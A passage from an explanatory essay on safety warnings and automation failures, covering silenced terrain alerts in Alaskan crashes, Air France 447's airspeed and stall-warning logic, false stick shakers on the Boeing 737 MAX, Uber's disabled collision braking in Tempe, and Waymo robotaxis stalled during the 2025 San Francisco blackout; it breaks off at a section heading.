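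The noise can also distract pilots from looking outside and talking to each other, and frequent false alerts make them more likely to ignore real ones. Responding to an alert can also be dangerous. Head describes the fatal crash of an air ambulance helicopter in 2013, in which the pilot was probably reacting to an obstacle alert when he climbed into cloud and lost control. Switching the warnings off completely is therefore a reasonable choice while a pilot is flying low in good visibility.

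However, this argument applies only while the pilot can see. According to the NTSB, the crashes happened after pilots had silenced the alerts in clear conditions and then met poor visibility. The alerts were still off when they became useful again. In the Togiak simulation, the alerts before the ridge began after the assumed climb, so the earlier ones must have stopped by then. A crew with the system on would have heard a new warning after a silence, which is far more informative than one that has been sounding since the start of the cruise.

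Operators don't seem to have wanted to do without the system altogether. They could ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for an exemption from carrying it, but none had done so by February 2018. This may be partly because they wanted to avoid paperwork, since pilots could already get most of the benefit of an exemption by using the switch.

### Ketchikan and the other crashes

A crash near Ketchikan on 25 June 2015 followed the same pattern, with more direct evidence about the switch. A de Havilland Otter floatplane operated by Promech Air was taking eight cruise-ship passengers back from a sightseeing tour. The pilot had less than two months' experience of such tours in the area. He took a short route over land instead of the longer one over water that pilots generally preferred in bad weather. The NTSB's report on the accident, also called *Collision with Terrain* (2017), explains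 that the short route passes two nearly identical mountains before it turns west. The pilot turned after the first one. The airplane pitched up sharply only in the last two seconds before it hit a 1,900-foot mountain at about 1,600 feet, killing all nine people on board.

Investigators found that an "Inhibit" switch had disabled the warning system, according to Aviation Week's *The Need For Terrain Warning Systems*. AVweb's *TAWS Turned Off Before Crash* describes inhibiting the system as common practice in mountainous terrain. The NTSB blamed the pilot's decision to continue flying by sight into cloud, where he lost track of his position, according to Anchorage Daily News' *NTSB blames flightseeing pilot, employer safety culture for crash near Ketchikan* (2017). A system that uses GPS to locate the airplane could have been especially useful because the pilot had confused one mountain with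 another. He had climbed high enough to clear the terrain on the usual route, so an alert after the wrong turn might also have stood out from the earlier nuisance alerts.

The NTSB lists three more fatal Alaskan crashes with the alerts off, at Aleknagik in 2010, Saint Mary's in 2013 and Juneau in 2015. The Saint Mary's flight was also Hageland's. In July 2018, less than three months after the Togiak report came out, the Anchorage Daily News' *Terrain warning system in floatplane that crashed near Ketchikan was turned off* (2018) described another.

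These crashes don't show how much silencing the warnings raises the risk. If most pilots on low flights silence them, most airplanes that crash on such flights will have them silenced, even if that makes no difference. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often pilots silence the warnings on flights that land safely. After the Togiak accident, Hageland asked its pilots to report each time they did so and received hundreds of reports, but it hadn't yet decided how to use them. The case against open-ended silencing therefore rests mainly on the Togiak simulation and on the fact that a warning can't help while it is off.

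### A brief silence that could last all day

The switch stayed in the inhibit position until someone pressed it again. Switching the warnings off was easy, but the pilot had to remember to switch them back on later, without a prompt. People often forget this kind of intention when they are busy, and pilots have an extremely high workload when they have just lost sight of the ground.

The white lamp was supposed to be a reminder. Hageland's chief pilot said it was very difficult to ignore, and another pilot called it obnoxious. But the NTSB pointed out that pilots who see the lamp on most flights may stop noticing it. The lamp would then have the same weakness as the alerts the switch silenced.

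Hageland had no written rule about when to switch the alerts back on. One pilot said he would do it after landing. Another did it during the descent, and advised colleagues who used the switch to keep a hand beside it until they were clear of the terrain. She thought she might once have found the alerts already off when she got into an airplane. The manufacturer recommended a test before every flight, which included checking the switch, but Hageland required the test only before the first flight of the day. The Togiak flight was the crew's third, so they might not have noticed if the alerts had been left off after an earlier flight.

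### Whether a time limit would have worked

After the accident, the NTSB (2018) recommended that the FAA change the equipment standard so that silenced alerts could not stay off indefinitely, but the NTSB didn't specify how. A timer is the obvious method, and its length matters a great deal.

Suppose a pilot cruises below 700 feet for 20 minutes and presses the switch again whenever the alerts return. The airplane then climbs and reaches a ridge three minutes later. After the climb, the alerts would be quiet for a while even with the system on. The timer may have any amount of time left when the climb begins. As in the Togiak simulation, "pull up" would sound 36 seconds before impact if the system were on.

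| Timer | Presses during the low cruise | Chance that the alerts are back on for "pull up" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 48% |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 24% |

A short timer gives much better protection but is a nuisance. A pilot who has pressed the switch ten times in 20 minutes may well press it again without thinking when the real warning comes. A ten-minute timer is less of a nuisance and would stop a pilot from leaving the alerts off for the next crew, but it would probably have failed at Togiak. The three-minute climb is an assumption, and a shorter climb would make the longer timers even less effective.

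The alerts could instead come back on when the airplane climbs to more than 700 feet above the terrain. The pilot would press the switch once for each stretch of low flying, and the alerts would be on again before the ridge on the simulated flight path. This wouldn't help a pilot who stayed low and flew into fog in a valley, so combining this rule with a fairly long timer might be better than using either alone. The combination would need testing in real terrain, where clearance can change from one valley to the next.

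### Lowering the required clearance

Reducing the threshold from 700 to 500 feet makes nuisance alerts less frequent. The Togiak airplane cruised between those two heights, so most of its low cruise would probably have been quiet, and the crew would have had much less reason to press the switch. The system would still have alerted the crew to a ridge directly ahead, although perhaps a little later.

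A pilot who flies at the legal minimum of 500 feet has little margin, because every small dip or rise in the ground will trigger an alert. Lower thresholds don't guarantee that pilots will leave the alerts on. The airplane that crashed at Juneau had a Class C system, which has smaller alerting thresholds than Class B, and its alerts were off too.

The NTSB noted that Hageland could also have raised its own minimum height. This would have stopped the nuisance alerts with no change to the equipment, but low cloud would then have forced pilots to cancel some flights or fly them on instruments. More than two thirds of Hageland's destinations lacked the infrastructure for instrument flight. After the accident the company tried to require instrument flight whenever the pilot and airplane were capable of it, but one of its pilots said the policy lasted only about two weeks. It later adopted a similar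 rule with exceptions and raised its minimum visibility for daytime visual flights to three miles.

### Training and written procedures

Hageland's training had obvious gaps. Its simulator had no TAWS, so the instructor had to tell the pilot that a warning had gone off. The ground course used material more than 20 years old and didn't cover current terrain warning technology. Better training could teach pilots to respond faster to warnings and to recognise worsening weather earlier. But the captain on the Togiak flight had performed the required escape manoeuvres in the simulator without any reported difficulty, and such practice does little to help a crew that has switched the warnings off.

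A written procedure can require crews to check the alert switch, but the check has to come at the right point in the flight. After the accident, Hageland added a step to its approach and landing checklist to make sure the alerts were on. The Togiak airplane hit the ridge about 10 nautical miles before the airport, apparently while still climbing or flying level, so the crew would probably not have reached that step. The new step mainly protects the approach and the next flight. Testing the system before every flight also can't help if the crew silences the alerts after take-off.

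The most useful rule would probably be to switch the alerts back on at the first sign of worsening visibility, before entering cloud. This would fit the reason for silencing them, but it depends on pilots noticing the change in time. At Togiak, the pilots either didn't notice or decided to continue. A procedure is therefore a poor substitute for a switch that resets itself, though it is easy to add alongside one.

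### What had changed by 2026

In 2017, the NTSB asked the FAA to find a way to reduce nuisance alerts without losing the protection. In 2018, besides the self-resetting switch, it asked the FAA to work with operators on procedures for when to test, silence and restore the alerts.

The FAA's response on procedures was weak. Head reports that the agency planned a safety alert for mid-2022 to help operators write them, but never published it. In March 2023 it issued a short notice instead, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*. The notice warns that routine use of the switch can make pilots complacent and asks operators to check that their training covers it. It isn't binding and doesn't suggest when to switch the alerts back on.

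The equipment standards changed more. At the FAA's request, a committee of the standards organisation RTCA studied several ways to reduce nuisance alerts, all of which had drawbacks, and published its findings in 2020. The FAA allowed some Alaskan operators to use Class C systems, and the required clearance for Class A and B systems fell from 700 to 500 feet. The lower figure had applied to Class B systems since August 2017, but only to new models. The Togiak airplane dated from 1995, and airplanes like it can stay in service for decades, so some older units with the 700-foot threshold may well still be flying in 2026.

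Head doesn't mention a self-resetting switch among the changes made by 2023. The FAA was still researching a ground collision avoidance system for aircraft that fly low near terrain. Like TAWS, such a system would have to warn pilots early enough to escape without warning them on every legal flight through a valley.

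## Airspeed failures in airliners: lost guidance and its simpler replacement

Unlike the pilots in Alaska, who chose to silence their terrain warnings, the crew of Air France flight 447 lost most of their automated help when the airplane's computers switched it off. The computers then restored part of it when the crew would have been better off without it. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders, which lay on the sea bed for almost two years.

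The flight director is a decision aid. It draws two green bars on each pilot's main display to show how to steer, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. The autopilot isn't a decision aid, because it flies the airplane itself. Both depend on the same computers, so one fault can disable both.

### How ice removed the speed reading

An airliner measures its speed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The faster the airplane flies, the higher the pressure in the tube. The A330 has three probes, each with its own sensors and computing, so one failure leaves two good speed readings.

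Ice crystals probably blocked all three speed probes within a few seconds. The airplane was at 35,000 feet near a cluster of storms, and crystals can enter a probe faster than its heater melts them. The pressure in the probe then falls, and so does the speed reading. In an example the BEA gives, an actual speed of 272 knots appears as 97, and the altitude reading drops by about 300 feet because the computers use speed to correct it. The blockage usually clears by itself after a minute or two.

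The computers compare the three speeds and discard one that differs too much from the other two. They need at least two valid speeds to work out any steering. Just after 2:10 a.m., two of the speeds dropped almost together, and the autopilot disconnected. Three seconds later the third dropped as well, which removed the automatic thrust control and the flight director bars. The flight controls had also switched to a backup mode that only warns of a stall, the loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. In normal mode, the A330 prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

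### What the crew had to do by hand

The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. They had to hold the wings level, keep the nose at a steady angle, set the thrust and work out what had failed. In Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots first switch off the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust. They then set a nose angle and a thrust that together are known to give a safe speed, and look up more exact values in a table, all without needing a speed reading.

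The airplane needed very little correction. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds with no pilot input, the airplane rolled slowly to the left, but its nose angle and altitude hardly changed. The pilot, however, made large control movements to stop a roll and pulled the nose up to about 11 degrees within ten seconds. The airplane climbed towards 38,000 feet and lost speed. He may have been reacting to the false drop in altitude, but the recordings don't show what he intended.

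The crew received no message that the speeds were unreliable. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the other copilot read them out one after another. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. One of the pilots pressed a lit button, possibly to stop it, but that button cancelled a different alert, and the correct button was the unlit one next to it.

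This fits the experiments in which people did worst after a highly automated system broke down, but suddenly losing the automation doesn't have to end badly. The BEA examined 13 earlier airspeed failures on A330s and similar A340s. The autopilot disconnected in all 13, yet no crew lost control. Apart from a few deliberate descents, they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. None carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure. These crews changed little and waited, and they survived, but their cases can't show how often such a failure is fatal because the reports come largely from crews who landed.

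### Guidance that came back on its own

After an airspeed failure, the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. The flight director, however, remained engaged. Its bars disappeared, then returned as soon as at least two speeds had been valid again for about a second. The recorders didn't store the bars' positions, so the BEA recalculated when they were visible and what they were guiding the pilot towards.

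| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Target of the flight director |
|---|---|
| 0:12–0:16 | Cruise altitude |
| 0:21–0:31 | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 0:37–0:38 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 0:42–1:35 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 2:47–2:53 | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 3:52–3:53 | Not recorded |

The airplane was climbing at about 6,000 feet a minute shortly before that rate became the target, so the flight director seems to have adopted the airplane's climb rate when the bars returned. A small label on the display showed the new target, but neither pilot mentioned it.

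The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting at 0:46. A pilot escapes a stall by lowering the nose, but for about 49 of those seconds the bars were guiding the pilot towards a climb.

By 0:42 two of the speeds were correct again, so the computers' check had worked as designed. It could show that the data were good enough to calculate steering, but not that an airplane running out of speed should still climb. The check can also accept wrong data. In two of the earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two speeds agreed but were both wrong.

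It is uncertain how much the bars contributed to the crash. They can't explain the pilot's first pull on the stick, which came before they returned. He may also have feared that the airplane was flying too fast, and in all 13 earlier incidents the bars came back without disastrous results. But during the stall warning he kept the nose close to the bars, on average slightly above them. The BEA thought the bars probably influenced him, but wrote in its recommendations that it wasn't sure he had followed them.

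Switching the flight director off completely was still clearly the better choice. The crew needed only a steady nose angle and thrust, so they would have lost almost nothing without the bars, while leaving them on exposed the pilot to bad advice at the worst moment. The procedure already required switching the flight director off, but nobody did so in the 13 earlier incidents, which suggests that a written instruction is unreliable when a failure startles the crew. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a pilot's action before the bars return. It also asked for bars that disappear or show suitable guidance during a stall warning.

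A US Army experiment supports asking for the pilot's consent. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators do several tasks at once while a computer estimated their workload and could automate some of the work. In some sessions the automation came on by itself, and in others the aviator had to accept it first. Aviators understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately when they had accepted it.

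Workload depended mainly on the display and was higher when the screen showed what the automation was doing and why. The worst overall results came from combining this display with forced activation. More explanation may therefore be a poor remedy for an already overloaded crew, although one clear message about the failed speeds would have been much shorter than the list on flight 447. The experiment tested how automation comes on and didn't measure what happens when it fails or disappears without warning.

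### Why the stall warning stopped

The stall warning uses sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. These sensors are physically separate from the Pitot probes, so the warning should have been a good fallback when the speed readings failed. However, the software made the warning depend on those readings in two ways.

First, the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning depends on speed. At high speed the wing stalls at a smaller angle, and in normal cruise the margin before the warning is about 1.5 degrees. When all three probes were blocked, the computers used the trigger for slow flight, around 10 degrees. The stall warning sounded twice in the first ten seconds, for less than a second each time. With correct speeds it would have sounded for about four seconds more. The other copilot asked "What is that?", and neither pilot mentioned a stall.

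The second link was a cut-off at 60 knots. An angle sensor needs enough airflow to give a valid reading, so the computers rejected the angles whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This was meant to prevent false alarms. On flight 447 it worked as follows:

1. The airplane stalled and began to fall, until the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees.
2. Air now reached the forward-facing probes from far below, and the measured speeds became very low.
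3. The computers rejected the angle readings, and the warning stopped although the stall was worse than before.
4. The pilot lowered the nose for a time, the angle decreased and the measured speeds rose.
5. The computers accepted the angles again, and the warning resumed.

A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall, but it is unclear whether the flying pilot did. The warning came back ten times, twice as the pilot pulled the nose up, so the pattern wasn't consistent. The BEA is more confident that the repeated stops and starts confused the captain, who had returned to the cockpit a few seconds before the warning stopped.

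The cut-off probably came too late to decide the outcome. By then, according to the BEA, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The more important failure was that nobody responded effectively during the 54 seconds when the warning sounded correctly. Keeping the warning on until valid readings showed the stall was over would prevent the cut-off, but a faulty sensor could then leave a false warning on for the rest of the flight.

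### Coloured bands in place of a number

Airbus had already developed a simpler substitute for a failed speed reading, called the Back Up Speed Scale. Barthe (2007), in Airbus's safety magazine, presents it as a way to reduce workload because it replaces the tables of nose angles and thrust settings. It was standard on the A380 and optional on the A320, A330 and A340.

The scale shows coloured bands instead of a speed in knots. In the green band, the airplane has a normal margin from flying too slowly or too fast. Amber bands lie on either side. The pilot flies to stay in the green. This is almost go/no-go guidance, except that the pilot can also see which way to correct.

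The bands come from the angle of attack, so blocked Pitot probes don't affect them. In steady flight, lift supports the airplane's weight, and the relation between angle and speed is approximately

V = √( 2nW / (ρ S C(α)) )

Here V is the speed a correct instrument would show, W is the weight, S is the wing area and ρ is the density of air at sea level. The load factor n is 1 in level flight and higher in a turn. C(α) is the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack α until the wing stalls.

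A computer needs the airplane's weight and load factor to calculate a speed in knots. It can mostly do without them when estimating how close the wing is to a stall, because a heavy airplane stalls at a higher speed than a light one but at about the same angle of attack. It still needs the position of the flaps and slats, the movable parts that change the shape of the wing. The fast end of the scale is less exact, because the angle for the maximum speed depends on the weight.

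Pilots can use the bands only at lower altitudes. The forum thread *The Airbus Back Up Speed Scale (BUSS)* quotes the pilots' manual. If all the speeds are unreliable below 25,000 feet, the crew switches off all three air data units, which calculate speed and altitude from the probes, and flies in the green band. Above 25,000 feet, the crew keeps one unit on so that the scale doesn't appear, and uses the tables.

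Figures from the BEA suggest a reason for the limit. One degree of angle corresponds to about 25 knots in cruise but only 5 knots during take-off or approach, so a sensor error of half a degree shifts the apparent speed by about 12 knots in cruise and by 2 or 3 knots near the ground. In cruise, an A330 flies only about 10 knots below its maximum speed, so a 12-knot error is larger than the margin.

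The coloured scale also has a serious drawback at any height. Once the crew switches it on, they can't return to the normal speed display during the flight, and GPS altitude replaces the usual altitude reading. This makes the scale a poor choice when ice will probably clear in a minute or two. The scale would not have saved flight 447, because the aircraft was well above 25,000 feet and the crew never started the procedure.

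The scale suits a lasting blockage much better. In July 2018 a Malaysia Airlines A330 took off from Brisbane with covers still on its Pitot probes. Its crew switched off the three air data units, flew by the coloured bands and GPS altitude, and landed safely. We can't tell from one safe landing how much the bands helped, since another crew might have landed safely using the tables instead.

### A backup speed in knots

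Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a newer version that calculates speed in knots from the angle of attack, weight and load factor. The calculated speed is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display draws a line through the last digit to remind pilots that it is imprecise. Each pilot can switch this version on and off with a button, so the crew can return to the normal speed reading when the ice has melted.

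The error still matters in cruise, where 15 knots is more than the usual margin below the maximum speed. Slowing by 10 knots would leave a margin of about 20 knots both below the maximum speed and above the lowest normal speed. The number is therefore accurate enough to keep the airplane within a safe range of speeds, but not to hold an exact cruising speed.

The computers can also compare the three probes with the backup speed, which is independent of them. The crew gets a list of the reliable speeds and advice on which one to display. That could have helped on flight 447, where the other copilot switched the flying pilot's display to a different probe just as the original one was about to recover, which left him with a wrong speed for longer. The A350 switches the display to a reliable speed automatically, and Airbus plans the same for the A380.

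Airbus has also stopped treating two failed speeds as a reason to remove all the automation. The upgraded system gives up its functions in stages:

| Speed information left | What continues to work |
|---|---|
| One air data unit | Autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust, without automatic landing |
| Only the calculated backup speed | The same, but the pilot has to select each target, such as a heading |
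| None | Autopilot holds altitude and heading only, with flaps and slats retracted, and automatic thrust keeps to the middle of the safe speed range |

With this design, the autopilot would probably have stayed on when flight 447's probes iced up, and the crew would not have had to take over suddenly. This is a good argument for graded assistance, because the system gives up only the functions that need an accurate speed. It is consistent with the case for switching the flight director off, because the two designs rely on different data. The old flight director came back when the iced-up probes happened to give matching speeds, whereas the new system checks the probes against a source that ice in them doesn't affect.

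The upgrade also puts a red "STALL" message on the display and limits how far a pilot can raise the nose in the backup control mode. Either change could have helped a crew that didn't react to the spoken warning. It is reasonable to expect the backup speed to help pilots perform better, but Airbus gives no test results comparing pilots with and without it.

### False stall warnings on the Boeing 737 MAX

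A backup that uses the angle of attack depends on the angle sensors, and these can fail too, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX. In the Lion Air crash of October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, a faulty sensor on the captain's side triggered the stick shaker, a stall warning that shakes the pilot's control column, although neither airplane was stalling. The false angle also distorted the captain's speed and altitude readings, because the 737 uses the angle to correct them.

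In the two crashes, which killed 346 people, the bad reading that caused the false warning also activated MCAS, a system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The warning wasn't the main cause of the crashes, and silencing the stick shaker would not have stopped MCAS. Boeing has since made MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors, but a single faulty sensor can still set off a false stall warning.

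The argument for letting pilots silence the stick shaker is that the shaking can last for the whole flight and makes the crew's other tasks harder. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same airplane to Jakarta with the stick shaker active for most of the trip. When the European Union Aviation Safety Agency cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021, it explicitly allowed crews to stop a false stick shaker to keep it from distracting them. Canada's regulator also accepted this. The FAA had cleared the airplane two months earlier without such a procedure.

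Flight 447 is the best argument against a silencing switch. Its stall warning was correct, but the crew had several reasons to think it was false. The first warnings were very short, the displayed speeds were obviously wrong, and many pilots believed that an A330 couldn't stall. In the similar incidents the BEA studied, almost every crew that heard the warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Some of those pilots probably would have silenced it if they could have done so easily. Silencing a real warning can remove the last chance to recover, which is worse than the extra difficulty of flying with a false one.

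In December 2022, Congress let the FAA certify the last two versions of the MAX without a more modern alerting system. In return, it required the whole MAX fleet to have a calculated angle of attack in addition to the two sensors, and a means of shutting off false stall and overspeed warnings. Requiring both makes sense because a pilot with two disagreeing sensors can't tell which one is wrong. A third value can show which, and if all three indicate a stall, the crew has no reason to shut off the warning.

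However, the third value helps only if the same fault doesn't affect it. A calculated angle that relied on airspeed would go wrong when ice blocked the Pitot probes, just as the stall warning did on flight 447. Each sensor drives the stick shaker on its own side, so in principle a crew could also keep part of the warning by silencing only the faulty side.

Airlines have until three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest MAX, to make the changes to airplanes already in service. The FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025, so the deadline can't fall before the end of 2028, and an unmodified MAX could still fly legally throughout 2026.

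## Driverless cars: a disabled collision warning and a flood of requests for help

In Uber's self-driving test cars, the manufacturer's collision warning and emergency brakes switched off automatically whenever Uber's driving software took control, whereas a pilot who silences a stall warning knows that it is off and why. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

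Uber's software steered, accelerated and braked by itself, so it wasn't a decision aid. But a person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and the collision warning would have been a decision aid for that person if it hadn't been disabled.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph at night on a road with street lights. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

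| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
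| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

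### A pause to prevent false alarms

Uber's engineers worried that the software would detect hazards that didn't exist and make the car brake or swerve violently, so they added a one-second pause in emergencies. They defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

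The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

The car's response after the pause is harder to defend. If braking within the software's limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It never braked hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

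The operator received no alert when the pause began, even though the system depended on her to act during that second. The alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. A false alert would have annoyed the operator but wouldn't have caused a dangerous manoeuvre, so there was much less reason to delay the alert than the braking. An alert at the start of the pause probably wouldn't have saved Herzberg, because 1.2 seconds is barely enough time to react.

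Removing the pause alone would also have achieved little. The software let braking build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so the brakes took up to 1.4 seconds to reach full force. On a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

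### What Volvo's system might have done

Volvo's own system, City Safety, warns the driver of a collision, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. After the crash, Volvo simulated the system with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

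City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Most of its advantage came from braking hard immediately.

The warning alone might have prevented the collision. The car was about 150 feet from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, and full braking could have stopped it in about 70 feet. To stop in time, the operator would have had a little over one second to look up and brake. A distracted person could easily take longer, but even late braking would have reduced the speed of the impact.

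These simulations assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo also had a stake in the result. According to the NTSB, City Safety could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the warning would have sounded.

Independent tests support Volvo's results, though less precisely. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. In European safety tests, a Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. City Safety would very probably have made the crash less severe, but it is less certain that the system would have prevented the crash.

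### Why Uber switched it off

Uber disabled Volvo's braking system to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", according to a preliminary report quoted by Fortune (2018). The final report describes two technical problems. Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies, so either system could have misread the other's signals. Volvo also hadn't designed the brake module to choose between braking commands from two independent systems. If Uber's software was steering around an obstacle while Volvo's system braked for it, the combined manoeuvre might have been worse than either alone.

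Uber could have considered keeping Volvo's warning and disconnecting only its automatic braking. That would have prevented competing commands but not the radar interference, and the operator would have heard nuisance alerts about hazards that Uber's software was already dealing with. Uber later fixed the interference by moving its own radars to another frequency, and it had both Volvo functions working during tests within nine months of the crash. It could probably have done the same before putting the cars on public roads, though this would have caused some delay.

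The NTSB criticized Uber for disabling the Volvo system without replacing everything it did. Uber's system had better sensors and a detailed map, but in some emergencies it was worse at avoiding a collision than the standard car.

### The operator as the only backup

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash.

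The disabled warning still matters, because collision warnings help distracted drivers most. Uber's design relied on an attentive operator, but the NTSB concluded that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation, especially automation that rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, so her performance without a warning was probably well below an ordinary driver's.

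Uber had removed other safeguards too. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more test cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Each of these decisions might have been acceptable if the other protections had remained.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes now stayed on, and engineers had set rules for which system took priority when both tried to brake. The driving software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. A camera-based monitor sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

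Uber also removed the one-second pause, in stages, and let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, which is encouraging, but the cars were then driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car at that speed has more time to examine a possible hazard, so the result doesn't show that Uber could have removed the pause safely at 45 mph.

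Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with newer software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. It did not need an emergency response because its prediction was better, but a car still needs that response for hazards its software recognises late.

### The blackout in San Francisco

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no operator in the car, but the software sends a question to remote staff when it can't clearly determine what to do.

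On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes the software sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car stood still until the answer came. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller outages.

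Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the failure. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above the usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to pull over and park, so it could return them to its depots in groups.

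Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. It also describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. Waymo adds that not every stop happened at a dark signal, since some cars were stuck in traffic.

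### Blocked emergency vehicles

The city's evidence appears in the SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Fire department records describe three incidents:

- At the substation fire, soon after 2:18 p.m., the first crew had to move a Waymo car to let other fire engines through.
- A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance, dispatched at 5:14 p.m., by 40 minutes.
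- Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, which firefighters had received at 5:32 p.m. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53 p.m.

The first incident came well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain it.

Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the Grant Avenue car at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times that day. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold, unable to get help with stuck cars.

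The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its records, which it keeps to run emergency services, probably omit many incidents because staff were busy. But the increase may also overstate the cars' effect, since a blackout causes congestion even without robotaxis, and people may have been quicker to report a stationary car that night. The transport agency says it can't cleanly separate the effects of the blackout from those of the cars. The three fire department incidents are much stronger evidence because they concern specific cars that blocked specific crews.

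Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension ended new trips but didn't clear the cars already on the road. This is an important limit on any comparison with a decision aid, which only advises. When a hospital turns off an alert, nurses can go on treating patients, but a driverless car that stops working becomes an obstacle until someone moves it. Switching the system off completely is therefore safe only if the car can first get out of the way.

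### How a surge becomes a queue

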